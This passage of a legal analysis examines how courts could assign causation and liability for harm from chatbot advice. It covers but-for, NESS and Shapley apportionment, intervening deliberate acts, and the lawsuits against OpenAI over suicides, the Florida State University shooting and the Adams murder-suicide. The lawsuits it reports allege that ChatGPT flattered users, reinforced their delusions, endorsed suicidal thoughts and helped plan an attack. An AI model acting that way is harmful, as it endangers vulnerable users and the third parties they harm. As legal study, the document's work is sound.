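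The substantial factor test is closer to the but-for test than its name suggests. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. It normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave out that sentence when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm alone, so jurors could find that the app was a cause even though the web page would have persuaded the user by itself. The word "substantial" does little to help them decide. The Third Restatement dropped the word and treats each of several sufficient causes as a cause of the harm.

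The English doctrine of material contribution goes back to *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956). A steel worker fell ill after breathing dust from two kinds of machine, and his employer was at fault for the dust from only one of them. He won because that dust had contributed materially to his illness. Murray and Crawford, in *Material contribution in fact*, quote Lord Reid's view that any contribution that is more than negligible must count as material.

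The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this doctrine to the final version of its statement on AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it applies when several parties in breach of duty contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not use it for harm from AI. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using AI. Each carelessly discharges the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution past a threshold.

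If neither plant could have crossed the threshold alone, both pass the but-for test, so the example as summarised hardly requires the doctrine. The doctrine becomes useful if there is a third plant and any two would have been enough. In a 2021 insurance case, the UK Supreme Court used the similar example of twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. The equivalent for bad advice is a user who acts on anything he has seen in two places, and who sees the pool chemical recommended in the app, on a web page and in a video. Each recommendation contributed, though none was necessary or sufficient.

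The guest faces two obstacles under this doctrine. First, it may require several wrongdoers. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reads the taskforce's version that way, although the other source of dust in *Bonnington* was innocent. An honest hobbyist who wrote the web page may have broken no duty to anyone, and so may not count as a wrongdoer. Second, courts have resisted extending the doctrine. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal kept it within narrow limits in a negligence case about psychiatric care and suicide, and retained the but-for test as the main rule.

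Contributing to a risk is not the same as contributing to the harm. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that a court rejected claims over Covid deaths in care homes partly for this reason. Similarly, an app that sometimes recommends pool chemicals increases the risk of poisoning, but that alone doesn't prove that it contributed to a poisoning at a particular dinner.

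The main English exception is *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed a cancer linked to asbestos after several careless employers exposed them to it, and it was scientifically impossible to identify whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer's carelessness had materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that courts could extend this approach to AI where the but-for test is impractical.

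The opacity of language models seems a weak reason to relax the rules on proving causation in advice cases, because it does not hide whether the user read the answer and followed it. *Fairchild* would be more useful if the user had consulted five careless apps and could not remember which one he believed. Even then, a court might refuse to extend the exception, because the uncertainty would come from his memory rather than from the limits of science.

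Richard Wright, an American law professor, developed a more general test called NESS, under which a factor is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions. If the app alone would have persuaded the user, then the app's answer, the user's trust in it, the sale and the dinner were together enough to poison the guest, even without the web page. The rest of that set would not have been enough without the app's answer, so the answer was a cause. The same reasoning makes the web page a cause. If the user needed any two of three sources to be persuaded, the set contains two of them, and each is necessary to it.

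The NESS test also distinguishes a page that the user read from one he would have found later. The unread page was not a cause, because it played no part in what happened. The app's answer was a cause, even if the user would certainly have found the page the next day. A court may still reduce compensation in such a case. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy who was losing his balance on a bridge grabbed a live wire and was electrocuted. New Hampshire's highest court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company owed almost nothing.

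Halpern objects that definitions like this one leave too much to the interpretation of ordinary words such as "sufficient". His equations are more precise, but he accepts that people can still disagree about which equations describe the world. In the salt example, much depends on whether this user would have acted on one source or needed two. Settling that requires evidence about his state of mind, whichever test of causation is used.

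### Putting a number on each cause

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a score for how much each cause matters. A factor that was not a cause scores 0, and a cause scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each supporter scores 1.

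All four steps that led to the poisoned dinner were necessary, so k is 0 and each step scores 1. The scores add up to 4, so they are not shares of a whole. If the user read both the app and the web page, and either alone would have persuaded him, k is 1 because one source would have to change before the other became decisive. Each source then scores 1/2.

An equal split can come from the Shapley value, a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. The parties are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each order assigns the harm to the party whose addition completes it. Four parties, whose steps were all necessary, can be added in 24 orders. Each party comes last in six of them, so each party's share is 1/4, or $250,000 of the guest's loss.

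The table compares the results. Its last three rows count only the sources of advice, leaving out the shop and the user.

| What happened | But-for test | NESS test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four necessary steps | All are causes | All are causes | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| App and page, either enough | Neither is a cause | Both are causes | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
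| App, page and video, any two enough | None is a cause | All are causes | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| App read, page certain to be found later | App is not a cause | Only the app is a cause | App 1/2, page 0 | 1/2 each |

The last row follows an example from Chockler and Halpern in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's responsibility score is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. By the same reasoning, an unread web page scores 0 but halves the app's score. The Shapley calculation in the table gives the unread page itself half the responsibility, because the calculation depends only on which combinations would have led to the harm.

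Neither number measures fault. A shop that sold the tub innocently gets the same score as an app that recommended eating the contents. The Shapley shares also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. Suppose one company trains the model and runs the app, so that the company, the shop and the user each bear a third. If the user also read a web page that would have persuaded him by itself, the company and the page each get 1/12, and the shop and the user each get 5/12. With damages of $1 million, the company would save $250,000 by finding someone else who had made the same mistake, and the shop would owe about $83,000 more.

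Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They also define a degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations that person believed possible, or should have believed possible, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

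This is closer to how lawyers think. A shop with no warning would expect almost none of the tubs of pool chemical it sells to end up in food, so its degree of blame is close to zero. But the formula leaves out the burden of taking precautions, which is central to negligence, and juries don't use the formula when they assign percentages of fault.

### Logs, re-runs and expert witnesses

A chat log can prove what the app answered, whereas most people can't prove what a human adviser told them. It may also show whether the user relied on the answer. The app's reply probably prompted the user to order the tub if he did so six minutes after reading it, but could not have if he ordered the tub the day before. The guest will have difficulty getting the log, because it is in the user's account and the user may also be a defendant.

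Both sides can use chat logs as evidence. Adam Raine's parents quote ChatGPT's replies to their son in their complaint. OpenAI responds, according to Mandagere, that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Both accounts could be accurate, and a jury would still have to decide what he would have done if the replies his parents quote had been different.

An English court may help a claimant when records are missing. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's employee claimed that noise at work had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach made the claim hard to prove. The taskforce suggests a similar approach where an application developer should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. This approach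 would not help the claimant if the user deleted the conversation or the company erased it under a reasonable privacy policy.

The taskforce believes that AI's opacity creates no worse problems of proof than courts face elsewhere. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, objected to the draft statement because claimants can hardly prove a fault in software they have no access to, especially before a lawsuit begins. This objection is persuasive when the claim is about a missing safety check, but less so when the question is what the app told the user. The revised EU directive partly addresses the objection through disclosure orders. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to think early about preserving audit logs, metadata and testing documents.

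Experts can also put the question to the model again. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce suggests that they run simulations with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results. A fair re-run needs the version of the model that the user consulted, the deployer's instructions, any stored memories and the whole conversation up to that point. Small differences can matter. In the Oxford trial, two participants described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

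A re-run can also fail to reproduce a dangerous answer by chance. At the invented rate used earlier, one dangerous answer in 10,000, an expert would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a surviving log shows the answer, a failed re-run is therefore very weak evidence against the log. If there is no log, a re-run that produces the answer shows only that the app could have given it.

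Re-running is more useful for testing whether a missing safeguard would have helped. But if the company has retired the model, an expert who tests its successor may be testing a model that already has the safeguard the guest says was missing. A company can withdraw a model from the public without deleting it, so a court should expect the company to keep a copy once it knows someone has been hurt.

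A toxicologist can explain what the chemical did to the guest, and a software engineer can estimate how often a filter would have worked, but neither is an expert on what this user would have done after a different answer. His earlier messages, searches and purchases are probably better evidence of that than a simulation of him by another language model. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their success in identifying conditions in each scenario was unrelated to the humans' success.

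### The bromide case

In the closest real case to the salt example, a man replaced his table salt with bromide after consulting ChatGPT. To find that the advice harmed him, a court would need evidence that bromide made him ill and that ChatGPT's answer led him to eat it.

The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong. Blood tests showed far more of it than normal, and he recovered after he stopped eating it and received treatment. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) notes that he had been distilling his own water because he feared contamination, which might suggest earlier paranoid tendencies, but it accepts that people without such a history can develop the same symptoms. It also describes an older patient poisoned by a stomach remedy containing bromide, with no AI involved. Bromide poisoning can therefore have other sources, but that case does not suggest one for this man.

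The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker, because it depends on the account he gave in hospital while recovering from psychosis. In a report quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, his doctors wrote that he had read that "chloride can be swapped with bromide", though probably for purposes such as cleaning. Without the chat log, nobody can tell whether the answer was clearly about cleaning, in which case he misunderstood it, or about food, in which case the advice was far worse.

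The doctors tried to reproduce the answer, but their result shows only that such an answer was possible. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, while the man may have used version 4.0, according to Live Science, and they did not know how he had worded his question.

Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*, warns that a single case report cannot establish causation. One report is indeed too little to conclude that chatbots commonly poison people, but a court would have to decide only whether one answer probably influenced one man. It could accept his testimony, especially if the date of his online order was consistent with his account.

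The defence that he could have found the information with a search looks fairly weak here, because he had already been reading about salt and had found only advice about cutting down on sodium. He decided to try eliminating chloride instead. That plan was his own, but on his account ChatGPT supplied the substitute, which he had not found in his reading. He might still have found it on a chemistry website if he had typed the same question into a search engine.

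His doctors presumed that a medical professional would have asked why he wanted to know. If ChatGPT had asked and then warned him, he would have had a reason to stop before ordering anything. It is harder to say whether he would have listened, since he had studied nutrition at college and was confident enough to experiment on himself for three months.

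## When a later deliberate act relieves the earlier parties

A company whose advice helped to cause an injury can still argue that someone else's later decision ended its liability. This defence is weak in the salt example because the cook did not know he was serving poison. It is stronger in the lawsuits over suicides and killings, where the user appears to have chosen the harm. Judges have two ways of deciding whether such a choice relieves the earlier parties of liability, and they can lead to opposite results.

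### Two views of a later choice

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the classical view in *Causation in the Law* (1959), basing it on how people ordinarily talk about causes. A man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If a breeze carries the flames into a forest, most people would say that he burned the forest down. If the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, most people would say that the stranger did. People tracing a disaster back to its cause usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed act like the stranger's.

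A Kentucky court had already reasoned this way in *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910). Petrol leaked from a derailed tank car, and a man struck a match near it. The railway's carelessness was the same whatever his reason, but the court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if he had been lighting a cigar, and not if he had meant to start a fire.

For Hart and Honoré, an act was not fully free and informed if the person was mistaken about what he was doing, acted under a threat, or was too young or ill to decide. The cook was mistaken, so even the classical view doesn't relieve the companies. They treated persuasion separately. Someone who persuades another person to act gives him a reason to do so, and may share responsibility for the result unless the other person had already made up his mind.

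Many American courts now ask whether the later act was one of the dangers that made the earlier conduct wrongful. The Third Restatement limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", and applies that limit to deliberate crimes as well as accidents. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay, because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out. (Hart and Honoré accepted such results as a separate kind of liability, for giving someone the opportunity to do harm.)

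Suppose the cook discovers that the chemical is poisonous and serves it anyway because he hates the guest. Both views probably relieve the deployer. Recommending pool cleaner as salt is careless because somebody might eat it by mistake, not because it helps murderers, who would be better served by an accurate app. Now suppose the cook had told the app that he wanted to make a guest ill, and the app had named the chemical. Under the classical view, the cook alone is still responsible unless the app persuaded him. The modern view doesn't relieve the deployer, because the risk that a malicious user will follow such an answer is why the app shouldn't give it.

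A weakness of the modern test is that its result depends on how broadly a lawyer describes the risk. It is easy to foresee that someone will use a chatbot to plan violence, but not that a particular man will attack a particular building in April. Yao discusses Lior's proposal that courts describe the risk broadly, so that AI failures count as foreseeable as a class even when nobody could predict the particular failure. Yao replies that this helps show that a company owed some care, but doesn't settle how to divide fault between the company and the user. He is right, although the broad description is still enough to defeat a company's claim that it could not have imagined any violent use.

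### Enabling torts

In a 1999 article, Stanford law professor Robert Rabin used the name "enabling torts" for cases in which the wrong is giving someone else the means or opportunity to do harm. The shop owner who gave a gun to a drunk man is an example. Another is *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), in which a driver left a truck in an alley with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it away and ran someone over. The truck's owner was liable for the driver's carelessness, not as a party to the theft. Other courts have rejected stolen-car claims on similar facts.

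Words can enable harm too. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener who reached a disc jockey as he drove around the area. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. Broadcasting that encouragement is closer to giving bad advice than selling a knife is. But the teenagers were reckless and did not mean to kill anyone, so the case only modestly supports holding a company liable for a murder someone else commits.

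Judges are more reluctant to hold an enabler liable the further it is from the crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The victims had not shown that more careful marketing would have kept those guns from the people who fired them, and the court worried about liability to an enormous number of people.

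The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the classical view and draws a comparison with a knife manufacturer. Freshfields explain that the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. They describe one exception, for an AI system that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards. Pinsent Masons quote the other, for a company that "had the power to prevent the misuse" but failed to use it when it should have. Legal IT Insider's summary omits both exceptions, as if misuse by a bad actor always relieved the developer.

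That exception could easily cover more cases than the rule. The operator of a chatbot can withhold an answer at the moment of misuse, whereas a knife maker has no control over a knife after selling it. For most chatbots, English courts will therefore have to ask whether the company *should* have prevented the misuse, as they would under the modern view. Pinsent Masons also report that the taskforce linked liability for misuse to how general a model is. This is sensible, because a company can more easily predict what criminals will ask an assistant for locksmiths than what they will ask a model that answers everything.

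### Suicide as a later act

Courts long treated suicide as the clearest example of an act that relieves everyone else of liability. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway's carelessness was not the proximate cause of his death.

One exception covers people whose job includes preventing the suicide, usually because they have the person in custody or under treatment. In *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom the London police knew to be at risk killed himself in a cell. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, so the police argued that the prisoner had chosen freely. The House of Lords held the police liable because a duty to prevent suicide would be worthless if the suicide itself relieved them of liability.

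Another exception applies when the defendant caused a mental illness that led to the suicide. In *Corr v. IBC Vehicles* (2008), a machine badly injured a factory worker, who became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because his depression had impaired his ability to make an informed choice. California has made liability harder to establish in negligence cases. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), someone who carelessly causes a mental illness is liable for a resulting suicide only if the illness produced an impulse the victim could not control. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the death.

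OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which pastors had counselled a young man who they knew had attempted suicide. After he died, his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court found that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. OpenAI can argue that if a pastor who meets someone face to face has no duty to refer him, a software company should not have one either. But the case mainly concerned a failure to help, while the chatbot plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's replies made things worse. Courts also sometimes require help. In 2018, Massachusetts' highest court held that a university must take reasonable steps once it actually knows that a student has stated a plan to kill himself.

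The complaints against OpenAI try to use each of these exceptions. Jacob Irwin's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) pleads an induced illness, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT about travelling faster than light left him with an "AI-related delusional disorder" and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. Irwin survived, so there was no suicide that could relieve OpenAI of responsibility. But if he proves that a chatbot caused his illness, families whose relatives died will use the same kind of evidence. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

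The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died, rely more on the information OpenAI held about him. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they claim that the company had accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to give him validation and guidance. This makes OpenAI look more like the police in *Reeves*, who knew which prisoner was in danger, than like a railway that injures a stranger. The comparison is imperfect because Shamblin was not in OpenAI's custody and could have stopped using ChatGPT whenever he was well enough to want to.

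His parents also allege that proper warnings would have made him more sceptical and prompted him to seek help. This claim is in some tension with the exception for illness, because a person who would have heeded a warning sounds like someone who could control what he did, which under *Tate* would help OpenAI. The plaintiffs' best answer is that a warning in the first week could have reached him while he was still well enough to respond, even if he was too ill to do so months later.

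Four of the complaints avoid the problem more neatly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that the complaints over the deaths of Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti plead negligence per se. They rely on the section of California's penal code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. A defendant who breaks that law can hardly argue that suicide was an unexpected later event, because the law exists to prevent suicide. But the crime must be deliberate, so either somebody at OpenAI would have had to intend the encouragement, or a court would have to find that intention in a language model.

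### The Florida State University lawsuits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on places, times and weapons (Fortune, 2026). Ikner had pleaded not guilty by the time Joshi sued (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August a survivor filed another federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen of its affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

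Joshi alleges that over several months ChatGPT flattered Ikner and encouraged his delusions. She also alleges that it answered his questions one at a time and never connected them. He allegedly discussed earlier school shootings, uploaded photographs of guns, and asked when the student union was busiest and what would happen after a shooting at his own university.

OpenAI moved to dismiss Joshi's case in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The motion appeared to still be pending in early December.

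Joshi said when she sued that OpenAI "knew this would happen". OpenAI's reply that it could not have known Ikner's plan doesn't really contradict her, because she describes the risk more broadly than the company does. The decorator in *Stansbie* also knew nothing about the particular thief. If ordinary care required OpenAI to guard against users planning attacks, an attack is within the scope of liability, and the company's ignorance of the date and place is a weak defence. It is harder to say whether ordinary care required OpenAI to recognise from Ikner's questions that he was planning one.

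OpenAI's position is stronger if the case is about a failure to warn, because the company then resembles the passer-by who sees a hole in the pavement, so Joshi does better to focus on what ChatGPT wrote. Under Florida law, the gunman's choice to shoot does not necessarily defeat her claim. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a shop that had sold a gun to a drunk customer, who then shot his former girlfriend. However, K-Mart could see its customer, and OpenAI will say that it saw nothing comparable.

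On the classical view, Joshi would probably need to show that Ikner's delusions deprived him of a free choice. Her own allegations make this harder to prove, since she says he asked about the right building and the likely press coverage, which seems to show deliberation. It would be harder still if a criminal court convicted him as sane.

Florida has also sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that everyone shares. The complaint alleges in an opening paragraph that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted", but the deception claim does not depend on any shooting. A company that misleads customers about safety breaks the statute whether or not one of them later commits a crime,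 so a gunman's decision is not a defense to that claim. That decision matters much more to the nuisance claim, for which Florida has to connect ChatGPT to the harm. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

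### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A bank acting for her estate sued in California state court that December, and his estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the federal complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

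Ikner allegedly asked how an attack might go, whereas Soelberg allegedly received a false reason for violence. A man who kills because he wrongly believes he is in mortal danger may act deliberately, but Hart and Honoré would not treat his act as fully informed. The Adams estate therefore has a better answer to the classical view than Joshi does, if it can prove where the belief came from. That may be difficult, because the federal complaint itself describes a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe", which OpenAI can quote as evidence that he was already ill. Carelessness that makes an existing illness worse can still lead to liability, but somebody has to show that it did so.

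OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the son's case because it largely mirrored the mother's (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. But he wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death "is not necessarily coextensive with" whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

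This is correct, and it affects more than the timetable. Both deaths allegedly resulted from the same conversations, but a jury could find that Soelberg was too deluded to judge his mother fairly yet understood what he was doing when he killed himself. It could also find the reverse. Adams was not the user, so OpenAI can't blame her for relying on ChatGPT. Soelberg's estate, however, has to explain why the company should compensate the family of a man who had just killed someone.

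Microsoft is also a defendant. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the coordinated litigation as being against both companies. The Adams estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Microsoft is further removed from the killing than OpenAI, and can point to OpenAI's decision to release the model as well as to Soelberg's decision to kill. Pointing to OpenAI's decision would not help Microsoft much if it really had the power to block the release, because an approval is supposed to prevent careless releases. If Microsoft was only an investor that received information, the claim is weak, because investing in a company does not ordinarily make someone responsible for testing its products.

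### Carelessly enabling a crime and knowingly helping with it

A plaintiff can also accuse a company of helping with the crime itself. Section 876 of the Second Restatement, as Yao summarises it, covers people who act under a common plan, who give "substantial assistance or encouragement" to conduct they know breaches another person's duty, or who substantially assist a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own.

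In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a woman liable for a killing that a professional burglar committed during a burglary. She had lived with him for five years and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. She was not there and did not know about the killing, but the court reasoned that she had knowingly helped an enterprise in which violence was foreseeable.

In a claim of aiding and abetting, the user's deliberate wrongdoing does not relieve the helper, as the companies' main defence would have it, because the claim depends on that wrongdoing. But the plaintiff has to prove knowledge, which a claim of careless enabling does not require. The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their relatives accuse OpenAI of both negligence and aiding and abetting, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

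*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how much knowledge a court may require. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism statute because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that the group was among their users, but their relationship with it was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", and the family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. The companies' software recommended the group's videos in the same way as any other content.

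The Court applied similar reasoning in 2025 when it rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers had assisted. Justice Elena Kagan contrasted the makers with a drug company in a 1943 case that kept encouraging one doctor to buy far more narcotics than an honest practice could use. The contrast distinguishes a seller who knows which customer is a criminal from one who knows only that some unknown fraction of its customers are.

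Chatbot companies resemble Twitter in what their staff know, but they resemble the burglar's bookkeeper in what their product does. Twitter's software passed along videos that other people had made, while a chatbot writes a new answer to fit what one person has just asked. It would be odd to call a human employee "passive" if he did the same for a customer whose plan he understood.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the case about instructions that plaintiffs most like to cite. A contract killer had followed a manual for hit men when he murdered three people, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and the parties settled before trial. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. An AI company is unlikely to concede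 this, and claims are harder to win without that intention. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a 19-year-old to suicide, partly because the singer had not addressed him or anyone else in particular.

### When only the software read the conversation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." If a human adviser had given the alleged answers, a court could ask what the adviser knew and then attribute that knowledge to the employer. But it is possible that nobody at OpenAI read any of ChatGPT's answers before the shooting, so there may be no such knowledge to attribute.

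A company ordinarily knows what its employees learn at work. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law does not apply this rule to computer programs, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The judges looked at the state of mind of the man who had written one side's program to decide whether that side knew of the mistake. The UK taskforce takes a similar approach to deceit. According to Slaughter and May, people are liable for an AI system's false statements only if they knew enough about the limits of what it would say and intended others to act on those statements, or were reckless about whether the statements were true.

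On this approach, OpenAI knew what its engineers knew, namely that some users would ask for help with crimes. *Taamneh* suggests that this general knowledge is not enough for aiding and abetting, so most such claims should fail when no person saw the conversation.

A middle case arises when a company builds software to sort conversations by danger and instructs it to restrict any account that scores above some level. The company has then decided in advance that such a score is a good enough reason to act, so a court could reasonably treat the score as notice to the company, even if no employee saw it. But a company could avoid such notice by not building the software, just as it could avoid a duty to report dangerous users. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not reliably prevent this. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly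 probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation, and a company that never looks for dangerous users has no belief about any particular one.

Negligence deals with this better, because it covers what a company should have known. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that a former boyfriend used ChatGPT while he harassed and threatened her. She relies on negligent entrustment, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes her argument that OpenAI should not "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew or should have known were dangerous. That doctrine developed around physical things such as cars and guns, and OpenAI can argue that an account is not a physical thing. But in one way the doctrine suits accounts better, because a company can close an account at any time, while a shop can't take back a gun once it learns that the buyer is dangerous.

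OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman's lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. If the woman can show that she or anyone else told the company earlier, nobody will need to argue that information held by its software counts as the company's knowledge.

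### A general tool and a stated plan

The companies' best argument is that a tool useful for almost everything will sometimes be useful for crime. Thousands of students who want a quiet table might ask when their union building is busiest. If answering exposed a company to liability whenever one of them turned out to be a murderer, it would have to refuse or monitor them all. Telephone companies, map makers and libraries face no such liability.

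This argument is convincing for a single innocent question, but less so when a company sells a product that links a user's questions over time. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's memory feature as making it "more helpful as you chat". A company that advertises this feature can't easily insist that a court consider each question alone.

The victims' best argument is that a chatbot can respond to a user's stated intentions, unlike a knife, Osbourne's record or Paladin's manual. A shop assistant who hears that a customer means to kill his brother, and then helps him choose a knife, has done more than sell a knife. Refusing such customers does little harm, because hardly anyone with an honest purpose says he plans a murder. People lie about their purposes, and novelists have legitimate reasons to ask about killing. But the company has a much better defence if the user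 deceived the system into helping him than if he told it the truth.

This argument is also narrower than it first appears. Joshi's case depends mostly on what many questions showed when read together, and the Adams case depends on beliefs that ChatGPT allegedly confirmed. In cases like these, the sensible response depends on how much it burdens other people. Suppose 2,000 users ask about shootings at a building and then ask when it is busy, and 20 of them are dangerous. Reporting all 2,000 to the police would be outrageous. Declining to say when the building is busy would mildly annoy the other 1,980, many of them journalists and frightened students. A duty to withhold an answer can therefore arise long before a duty to report anyone.

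Withholding that answer might not have saved anybody, though, because a student can learn when a building is busy by standing outside it. On the modern view, the claim that ChatGPT supplied information for an attack is fairly strong on scope of liability but weaker on the but-for test, because most of the information was easy to find. Months of encouragement would be harder to replace with a search. If Joshi can prove that ChatGPT gave Ikner that encouragement, and that he would not otherwise have carried out the attack, the encouragement claim is the stronger part of her case.

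## How the user's reliance or misuse counts

Even when the user's decision does not relieve the companies of liability, it can reduce what they pay. If the user is injured, careless reliance on the advice usually reduces the user's compensation. If someone else is hurt, such as the dinner guest, the user's carelessness makes the user another defendant but doesn't count as fault by the guest. English lawyers call a claimant's own fault contributory negligence. The passage Pinsent Masons quote from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce covers only the fault of the person harmed, although Pinsent Masons describe the defence as based on the negligence of "third parties".

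### From reasonable trust to a known risk

The table shows how a user's conduct usually affects the user's own claim.

| What the user did | Example | Usual effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relied reasonably | Buys a supermarket salt substitute the app recommended, unaware of having kidney disease | None |
| Relied carelessly | Cooks with the pool chemical without reading the label | Reduces it |
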